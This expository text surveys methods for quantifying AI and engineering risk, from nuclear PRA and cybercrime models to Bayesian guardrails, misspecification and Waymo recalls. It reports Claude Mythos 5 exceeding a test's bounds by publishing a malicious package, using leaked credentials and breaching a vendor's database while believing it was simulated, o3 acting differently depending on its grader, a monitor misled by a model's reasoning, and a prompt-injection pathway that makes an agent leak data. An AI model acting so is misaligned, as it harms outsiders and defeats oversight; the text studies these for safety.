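There are few past accidents from which to estimate the probability of harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes this lack of precedents as a significant difficulty, and adds that no existing cybersecurity benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) links its scores to concrete threats. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that tests establish only the minimum a model can do, because testers may fail to draw out a capability it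 has.

Capabilities can also change between assessments. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the cyber capabilities of leading models were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend. The first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth in a year and the second 5.9-fold, so an assessor who used the first to plan a year ahead could have underestimated growth by a factor of two.

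### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had to estimate the probability of disasters that had hardly ever happened. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), starts with an initiating event, such as a power cut at a reactor. An event tree branches at each safety system, which either works or fails, and fault trees are used to estimate the failure probabilities. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of that sequence. Adding the frequencies of all sequences that damage the core gives the core damage frequency. In an invented example, a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators fail to start with probability 0.002, and engineers fail to restore power in time with probability 0.3. This sequence damages the core 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.00003 times a year. Further stages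 estimate how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full study of this kind, WASH-1400, in 1975. Critics objected that it understated its uncertainty, and in 1979 the commission withdrew part of its support. But the study had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. The accident at Three Mile Island later in 1979 involved a stuck valve and operator errors. The study was therefore useful for finding weak points, even though its overall risk estimates were disputed.

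A neural network can't be divided into parts with recorded failure rates, as a reactor can be divided into pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues keep the structure of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) but replace most of the recorded rates with judgements in broad bands. An assessor works through four groups of properties: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each property, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that property alone reached its highest plausible level. This includes harm from competence, such as a well-planned attack, and from incompetence, such as bad advice to power station operators.

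The assessor then writes each scenario as a chain of events, working forwards from the system's properties or backwards from the harm. They estimate the scenario's severity and its likelihood within a fixed period, such as a year. A spreadsheet converts each pair of estimates into a risk level from 0 to 9. The table shows the six severity levels and the risk levels for two of the nine likelihood bands.

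| Severity | Deaths, at least | Example | Risk level if likelihood is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Risk level if likelihood is 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Multi-car crash | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | Plane crash | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 700 | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 40,000 | Iraq War | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | Second World War | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 500 million | Third World War | 8 | 7 |

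At the highest severity, making a disaster a thousand times less likely lowers the risk level only from 8 to 7. This keeps attention on the worst outcomes but hides most of the benefit of a very good safeguard.

Small probabilities are hard to judge, even with everyday comparisons. Wisakanto and colleagues offer such comparisons for each likelihood band, but some are in the wrong band. They place rolling a double six three times in a row between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but its probability is 1 in 46,656.

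### One pathway in numbers

One of Wisakanto and colleagues' pathways involves an AI agent that looks up information in a company's document store. An attacker plants a document there that contains hidden instructions. The agent retrieves it while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data. Wisakanto and colleagues give no probabilities for this pathway, so the figures here are invented, and each is conditional on the steps before it.

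| Step, within one year | Probability |
|---|---|
| An attacker prepares a document and tries to plant it | 0.3 |
| The store accepts the document | 0.5 |
| The agent retrieves it and follows the instructions | 0.3 |
| Other controls fail to stop the data leaving | 0.2 |

The product is 0.009, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the leak costs $50 million, its severity is 1, the level that starts at $10 million, and the risk level is 3. If thousands of companies use the same agent and one document works against all of them, the loss may exceed $7 billion. A loss that large raises the severity to 3 and the risk level to 5, although the probability is unchanged.

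The third figure might come from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Wisakanto and colleagues would treat a 30% success rate as partial evidence, because test conditions may differ from real use. The other three figures are mostly judgement. If all four were three times too high, the true probability would be 81 times lower, at about 1 in 9,000. The scenario would move down only one band, because the bands are so broad.

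The final report card shows the highest risk level of any single scenario instead of the combined risk. Suppose an assessor finds 100 independent scenarios of severity 3, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000. The probability that at least one happens is about 5%, which would give a risk level of 6, but the report card would show 4. A separate matrix counts the scenarios in each band, so a careful reader can notice the difference.

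When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning and then use the highest estimate that remains. This guards against complacency, but larger teams will tend to produce higher figures. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the estimates are subjective and may not be reproducible. They argue that a broad assessment is still worth having because "a mediocre answer to the right question" can be more useful than a precise answer to a narrower one. That is a good argument for using the method to find and rank dangers, but a weaker one for trusting the absolute probabilities, which nobody has been able to check for events that have never happened.

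### A network model of cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, chose a narrower subject with more data. The project, led by the research organisation SaferAI, built Bayesian networks for nine kinds of cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Each network estimates

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

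The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage, such as gaining access or moving through the victim's network, given that the earlier stages succeeded. In an invented example, 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, which adds up to $50 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the harm rises about fivefold, to $253 million a year.

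To estimate harm without AI, Murray and colleagues used data on past attacks, which are patchy because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. To add the effect of AI, they used two benchmarks, Cybench, which contains 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software weaknesses. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given level. The experts assumed that attackers had full use of the model, with no working safeguards.

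Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part, and all nine considered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range for each factor, discussed their answers, and then estimated again. The researchers turned these answers into probability distributions. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a distribution with mean

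(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the number is most likely 20 but could be from 10 to 100, the mean is about 32. The program then drew thousands of samples. It took all the factors in each sample from the same expert, so that a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates stayed together.

The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five invented expert personas in place of human experts for the other eight scenarios. In the scenario that both the model and the human experts assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If three factors that are multiplied together are each 70% too low, their product is about 37 times too low. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

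The human estimates were also widely spread. Their mean was above the 75th percentile of the sampled results, so a minority of very high values largely determined the expected loss. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. As Murray and colleagues argue, publishing the estimates lets experts see exactly where they disagree. But experts who think the model's whole structure is wrong can't record that disagreement in their estimates.

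With the AI of October 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But the model also produced narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the original data, which lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. Part of the fall therefore seems to be an artefact of the method.

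The network treats the factors as separate, although more profitable attacks would probably attract more attackers, and heavy losses would lead companies to spend more on defence. Ignoring these opposing effects could make the estimate too high or too low. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model defenders' responses in detail and that no objective data link benchmark scores to changes in the network's factors. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Data on past attacks provide a partial check on the calculation, but there is still no comparable check on the part about AI.

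*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports estimates of the risk from self-spreading programs like WannaCry and NotPetya, which destroyed data around the world in 2017. GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters about a world in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the most powerful kind of exploit. In that world, the median estimate of the probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times as high. Expected annual damage was two to five times as high, in the tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most. The estimates are also conditional, so a year without such a worm would be evidence against them only if attackers had gained the capability.

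### Risk reports from a laboratory

Anthropic has expressed its overall risk ratings in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company bases such ratings on arguments about what the models can do, how they behave and which safeguards are in place. One reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and nobody can calculate expected harm from the phrase.

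METR (2026), an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that sabotage risk from the later model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is weak evidence about the rate of failures, since by the 3/p rule, eight weeks without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of up to one every 2.7 weeks. It is better evidence about the model's abilities, because if the model had dramatic hidden capabilities, one of its many users would probably have seen some of them.

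In February 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR disputed the argument for the rating, and a numerical rating based on the same argument would have been no more reliable.

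Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also disclosed that safeguards against helping to build biological weapons had not run on the contractor chats for eleven months. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says this led Anthropic to revise an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks. Anyone estimating the probability that the safeguards would fail would have needed to include the chance that they were not running. The same commentary reports less confidence in the rating for automated research, because models had reached the top of the best available tests.

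### Guarantees instead of estimates

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes looking for a provable limit on harm. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the small car example from the section on verification, the MDP is the world model, the formula P≤0.002 [F collision] is the safety specification, and the model checker is the verifier.

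One objection to estimating this probability is that nobody has an adequate world model for a general-purpose system. To bound the harm from a chatbot's answers, the model would have to cover what millions of people might do with them. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can leave details open, as an interval MDP does by using ranges for transition probabilities, so long as it does not exclude what really happens. They add that AI systems could help people write and check such models. This approach works well for limited tasks with known physics. For open-ended uses, ranges wide enough to include what really happens may give an upper bound on the probability of harm that is too close to 1 to be informative.

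A second objection is that people cannot define harm precisely. A formula that forbids any death would stop a hospital from using AI in surgery, while one that lists particular accidents will miss others. Designers can begin with narrow specifications for particular uses, but then the proof covers only the harms they specified.

### A bound that allows for doubt about the world

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from many possible theories of the world instead of one trusted model. A Bayesian oracle holds a probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive. Before an agent acts, the oracle looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, by maximising

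P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action)

Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder of files. The oracle considers three theories, again with invented figures.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the files | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Some are the only backups | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| A running system depends on them | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

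The products add up to an average probability of harm of about 2.8%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the deletion. The cautious method uses the second theory, which has the highest product, and blocks the deletion because the probability of harm under that theory is 20%.

If the data are i.i.d. and the theories make different predictions, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable one. From then on, the theory with the highest product must predict at least as much harm as the true one, because a less probable theory can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm. The oracle cannot determine when this has happened. If the third theory in the table is true, the cautious estimate of 20% is still far below the real probability of 90%.

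A weaker bound holds without i.i.d. data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however long the oracle runs. It follows that

P(harm | true theory, action) ≤ highest product / (δ × prior of the true theory)

The prior must give the true theory a positive probability, and the designers must assume a minimum for that probability because they do not know which theory is true. If the three theories began with equal priors and δ is 5%, the bound on harm from the deletion is 0.018 / (0.05 × 1/3), or 1.08. This bound gives no information, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

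More data do not always solve the problem. Even if the oracle becomes certain that nobody needs the files, the bound is 60 × 0.001, or 6%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would still block the deletion, although it is safe 99.9% of the time. With a million equally likely theories instead of three, the multiplier would be 20 million. A larger set of theories is more likely to include the truth, but it makes a guardrail using this bound more likely to block useful actions. Calculating the posterior exactly is impractical for realistic sets of theories, so a working oracle would have to approximate it and allow for the error.

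### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues develop this idea into "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action leads to harm and rejecting the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The researchers hope that a predictor without goals would lack the incentives that can lead an agent to resist control.

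The probability of harm is hard to estimate when a question assumes a very unlikely premise. The probability of harm given a premise is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the premise. If the premise has a probability of one in 100 million, an error of one in a billion in the probability of both changes the answer by ten percentage points. If the premise has zero probability, the answer is undefined. The proposed guardrail can therefore reject questions whose premise is too improbable, especially when harm could result. This is sensible for fanciful questions, but the guardrail might also reject questions about an unprecedented accident, which may look almost impossible beforehand.

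*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses the difficulty of defining harm. People describe the harmful event in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns probabilities to several interpretations of that description. If it gives 80% to an interpretation under which an action has a 0.1% probability of harm, and 20% to one under which the probability is 50%, the average is about 10%. An unlikely interpretation can therefore be enough to stop the action. People still have to decide what counts as harm, and an interpretation that the predictor never considers has no effect on the estimate.

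The guardrail in the 2026 design withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, log[p / (1 − p)], by at least a threshold α compared with withholding it. With α = 0.5, it would block an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, an increase of 0.69 in log-odds, but allow one that raises the probability from 30% to 40%, an increase of 0.44. Like a shield with a relative threshold, this rule is looser when the danger is already large.

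The design also limits the total increase over a sequence of outputs, measured against a system that always abstains. A shield's threshold on single actions does not limit this total. Designers are supposed to choose α cautiously to allow for errors in the predictor's estimates. To do that well, they need to know how large the errors are, but for a harm that has never happened, they have no record to check the estimates against.

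## What happens when the model leaves something out?

The Bayesian oracle's bound on harm holds only if the true theory is among those the oracle considers. Fault trees, MDPs and failure rates from driving records are similarly limited, because each gives probabilities only for events that somebody built into it. Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of its possible settings matches the process that produced the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) states that analysts almost never have a model that matches exactly. The mismatch matters only if it changes the answer they need.

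### A component with good and bad days

Suppose a component in a fleet of cars fails on 0.1% of trips on 95% of days, and on 10% of trips on the other 5% of days. Its average failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.595%. An analyst who doesn't know about the bad days assumes one constant rate and updates a uniform prior with every trip. After 100 days of 100 trips each, the 95% interval for the rate is about 0.3 percentage points wide. After 10,000 days, the interval has shrunk to 0.03 points and lies close to 0.595%.

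The constant rate of 0.595% gives a good estimate of the failures to expect in a year (about 217), but a bad estimate of how often many failures happen on the same day. At that rate, the probability of five or more failures in a day's 100 trips is about 0.035%, or one such day in eight years. But 5% of days are bad days, which produce five or more failures with probability 97.6%, while good days practically never do. The true probability for a random day is therefore 0.05 × 97.6%, or about 4.9%, which means one such day every three weeks. The analyst's figure is about 140 times too low, even with 10,000 days of data.

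More data doesn't help because Bayes' rule only moves probability between the hypotheses in the model. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that when the truth is not among them, the posterior still settles down, under certain conditions, near the hypothesis closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

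KL = Σ g(x) × log[g(x) / p(x)]

where g(x) is the true probability of outcome x and p(x) is its probability under the hypothesis. The least bad constant rate is 0.595%, although the component does not fail at that rate on any day. If 10,000 trips include 60 failures, the posterior favours a rate of 0.6% over 0.1% by more than 10²⁴ to one, even though 0.1% is correct on 19 days out of 20.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes how an analyst can become strongly convinced of one of two equally bad hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but the analyst considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60%. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 91% chance that the analyst will be more than 99% sure of one of them.

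The intervals are misleading too. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value can be arbitrarily far from 95% when the model is misspecified. In the component example, failures cluster on bad days, so the observed average varies about three times as much as the constant-rate model implies. Over a long period, only about half of the analyst's 95% intervals would contain the true average.

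Jewson describes a common correction that gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power w below 1. A w of about 0.11 would give these intervals the right width. But the corrected model would still give five failures in a day a probability of about 0.035%, because it includes only constant rates.

### Wrong numbers, wrong structure, missing variables

Analysts can correct a wrong parameter by collecting more data. For example, someone who knows that there are good and bad days but has only two weeks of records has a 49% chance of having seen no bad days, and may guess that 1% of days are bad. A longer record will correct the guess. Jewson similarly notes that the influence of a prior fades as data accumulate, while the effect of a misspecified model generally does not.

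Assuming a constant rate is a structural error. The data may reveal it, but only if the analyst examines them in a way the model does not require, such as by date. A dated log would show about five days in the first 100 with roughly ten failures each, while the constant-rate model gives even two days with five or more failures a probability of only 0.06%. A log of totals would not reveal the error, because 595 failures in 100,000 trips fit a constant rate perfectly.

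Suppose the analyst sees the pattern and switches to a model with two rates. Five bad days in 100 are compatible with a true share of bad days between about 2% and 11%, and more data will now narrow that range around the true value.

The two-rate model may still lack a variable. If fog causes the bad days, the model gives tomorrow a 5% chance of being bad regardless of the weather forecast. It also predicts the same average failure rate in every city, but in a city with fog on 30% of days, the true rate would be 3.1%, about five times the prediction. If a cause never varied while the engineers collected their data, they cannot detect its effect from those data. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) points out that analysts can discover that a model is misspecified but can never be sure that it is not.

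### Accidents without failures

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer behind STPA, thinks that failure probabilities leave out much of what causes accidents. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) argues that the usual methods describe accidents as chains of failure events in a design that does not change, and so have difficulty with software errors, complicated human decisions, pressures inside organisations, and accidents caused by interactions between parts that have not failed. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) extends the criticism to HAZOP, fault trees, bow-tie diagrams and standard PRA, and says that their assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete.

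A 1993 landing in Warsaw illustrates Leveson's point. The airliner's software blocked the thrust reversers in flight, a sensible precaution. When the aircraft hydroplaned on the wet runway, the software treated it as still airborne, so the pilots could not use the reversers in time and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. A fault tree built from the failure rates of the reversers, sensors and computer would have missed this accident, however accurate the rates, because the software did what its designers had specified.

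Risk analysts can reply that PRA can cover more than broken parts. The reactor study WASH-1400 included operator errors in 1975. An analyst could add a node for a wet runway and another for software that classifies a landed aircraft as airborne, and estimate the probability of both from landing records. Critics also complain that PRA assumes independent failures, which is true of a simple fault tree but not of a Bayesian network with a node for the shared cause. STPA doesn't estimate likelihoods, so if it identifies 200 unsafe control actions and there is money to fix ten, engineers still need some idea of how likely each one is.

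Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) blame bad results on poor assessments more than on the method. That defence is useful only if reviewers can recognise a poor assessment before an accident. But after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Lloyd's Register Consulting asked more than 50 risk professionals how PRA could remain relevant, and said the disaster had convinced many of them that they might have to change how they do it. *Probabilistic Validation Methodology for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2024) describes work at a laboratory for socio-technical risk that aims to extend PRA and test its models.

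Leveson seems to be right about omissions, and the risk analysts seem to be right about what can be done once somebody has noticed one. An analyst can easily include the Warsaw accident in a network now. Before 1993, the analyst would first have had to ask when a correct command could do harm, which is the kind of question STPA prompts.

Safety analysis of systems with learned components needs to cover both interactions between components and failures of individual components. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that many accidents come from drawing the system boundary too narrowly. They cite a study in which Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to software that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. But Bloomfield and Rushby add that current AI components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of ordinary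 component failures, such as a camera missing pedestrians, which an analyst who studied only interactions would neglect.

### Models of agents

An agent makes omissions more likely, partly because its actions change the world the analyst modelled. If a route planner forecasts a jam on one street and sends 1,000 cars down another, its forecast will be wrong for both streets. Transition probabilities that engineers measured under an old policy may also not hold under a new one. For example, if the new policy makes cars always stop for people, people learn to step in front of them.

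An agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains it. Its memory is part of that world, so a full record would have to include the whole memory and everything outside it. A compact set of physical laws might fit in memory, but the agent could not work out all their consequences, including the results of its own calculations, before they happened. Alignment researchers call this the problem of embedded agency.

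If the exact truth is too large to be one of the Bayesian oracle's theories, its prior is zero and the bound on harm becomes infinite. The agent then has to rely on theories that are approximately right. This may well be good enough, but the theorem doesn't establish how good. Kleijn and van der Vaart's result guarantees only that the agent will settle on the closest theory it has.

Finally, an agent may behave differently when it treats its surroundings as a test, as the late version of o3 did when it broke its promise in 87% or 9% of runs depending on what it had learned about its grader. A tester then measures

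P(harm) = P(treats as test) × P(harm | treats as test) + P(treats as real) × P(harm | treats as real)

with the weights of the laboratory. Suppose a model does something harmful in 40% of the runs it treats as tests and 0.1% of the others. If it treats 80% of laboratory runs as tests, the measured rate is 32%. If it treats 1% of real tasks as tests, the rate in use is 0.5%. The laboratory figure is too high here, but it would be too low for a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

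### A test that was not closed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. The model had created this opportunity itself, so a list of possible states written before the run would probably not have included it.

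The testers wrongly assumed that the test environment was closed. If it is certain to be closed, the probability of harm to outsiders is zero whatever the AI model does, and a tester has no reason to keep the usual safeguards on. Anthropic ran these tests without them, as is standard for such evaluations. If the testers had allowed even a small probability of an open connection, their estimate of the risk would have depended on the model's behaviour and the missing safeguards.

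A second assumption, that a model would stop once the evidence pointed to real targets, was only partly correct. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A wrong belief about the network therefore explains only part of what happened.

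Anthropic then built a simulated version of the task and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, which this time was correct. The percentages are hard to apply to real use because the situation was simulated and the test software actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the rates.

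### Cars in a closed lane

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. They hit nothing and injured nobody. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. It also cited a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department objected to "recurring incursions" that had continued despite corrective actions.

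*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the earlier incursions. Cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times, once on 11 April, five times on 19 April and seven times on 18 May. If 13 independent entries had fallen at random over those 38 days, the probability of seven or more on one day would be less than one in a million. The entries clustered like the failures of the component with bad days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the number of closures they have encountered is a better guide to this hazard than the number of miles they have driven.

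The NHTSA filing gives two possible reasons why the cars entered construction zones, and both can apply at once. A car may fail to recognise the zone, which means it has the wrong belief about its state, or it may give too much weight to avoiding another hazard, which means it has the wrong utilities. By the end of June, Waymo had updated all 3,871 vehicles to improve how they recognise construction zones and weigh hazards, and to slow them down whenever they detect that they may be in a construction zone.

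Cars entered the closure in November, which suggests it was also wrong to assume that software that handled the known closures would handle later ones. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that two more recalls followed, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control.

None of this contradicts Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes. Entering a work zone without a collision does not count as a crash, so a model of injury crashes leaves it out. The record is still good evidence about the hazards that cars met often during those miles, but it is weak evidence about the danger to a crew working behind cones.

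### Using ranges of probabilities

One remedy when exact probabilities are unknown is to use a credal network, a Bayesian network whose tables contain sets of probabilities. It returns a lower and an upper limit for each result. For the component, an analyst who has seen five bad days in 100 could enter a share of bad days between 2% and 11%. The probability of five or more failures in a day then also lies between about 2% and 11%, a range that includes the true 4.9%.

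An analyst who doesn't know that bad days exist can use a cruder set, which allows the model to be wrong in any way on a fraction ε of days. With ε = 5%, the upper limit for the constant-rate model rises from 0.035% to about 5%. But nearly all of that limit is ε, which the analyst has to guess. Calculating exact limits for a large credal network can also take impractically long. The ranges still leave out any cause that has no node, unless the analyst adds an allowance like ε.

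A robust MDP applies the same idea to decisions. It looks for the policy π with the best value V under the worst model M in a set U:

max over π of [min over M in U of V(π, M)]

The interval MDPs described earlier are a special case. How much value a robust policy gives up depends on how much the set of possible models contains. Suppose every trip brings a benefit of 1 and a failure loses 50. If the set limits the failure rate only to between 0.1% and 10% on every trip, the worst-case value of a trip is 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4, and the robust policy is never to drive. If the set also limits bad days to at most 11% of all days, the worst-case average is +0.41, and driving is worthwhile. Standard algorithms often cannot use that second limit, because they let the worst case vary separately at every step to keep the calculation manageable.

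Identifying the missing variable can be more useful than just allowing for its effects. A car that drives every day earns an average of 0.70 per trip, while one that could detect bad days and stay in the garage would earn 0.90 per planned trip and avoid 84% of the failures.

### Monitors, margins and layers

Monitoring an assumption often takes little effort. For the component, an operator could raise an alarm after any day with five or more failures. If the failure rate were constant, the alarm would sound falsely about once every eight years. With the true rates, it has a 99% chance of sounding within 100 days. A program that tried to contact an outside address before each cybersecurity test would probably have exposed the open connection. But these monitors check only assumptions that somebody has written down, and the component's alarm sounds only after the failures have happened.

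Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how a check can inherit a mistaken assumption. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but this selection missed some in which a model also had access, including the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

A safety margin protects against errors that nobody has identified, as long as they are no larger than the margin. If every failure of the component needs a tow truck, four trucks a day would be too few on one day in 20, although the constant-rate model suggests that four are enough. With 20 trucks, the operator would run short on about one day in 25,000, but most of the trucks would stand idle on 95% of days. Waymo's cars make a similar trade-off when they slow down for a construction zone that may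 not be there.

Independent layers of protection do not require a correct model of the component they guard. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach for AI because they consider it infeasible to understand learned components well enough to rule out faults. They propose surrounding each learned component with simpler guards, the last of which is a conventional safety channel like those described earlier. However, a guard that must detect a construction zone may also need a learned component.

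Layers of protection can also share a false assumption, just as redundant sensors can all perform poorly in fog. Anthropic found an example when it tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, designed to catch sabotage and reckless actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated the environment as simulated, based on the model's written reasoning. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The classifiers that normally block cyberattacks would have stopped the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, but testers turn them off in such evaluations because they flag so much legitimate work.

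Bloomfield and Rushby count recovery after a failure as a further defence, except against irreversible harms. For those, they suggest detecting near misses early enough to act on them. A car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody is a near miss, and an operator who records only crashes will not learn from it.
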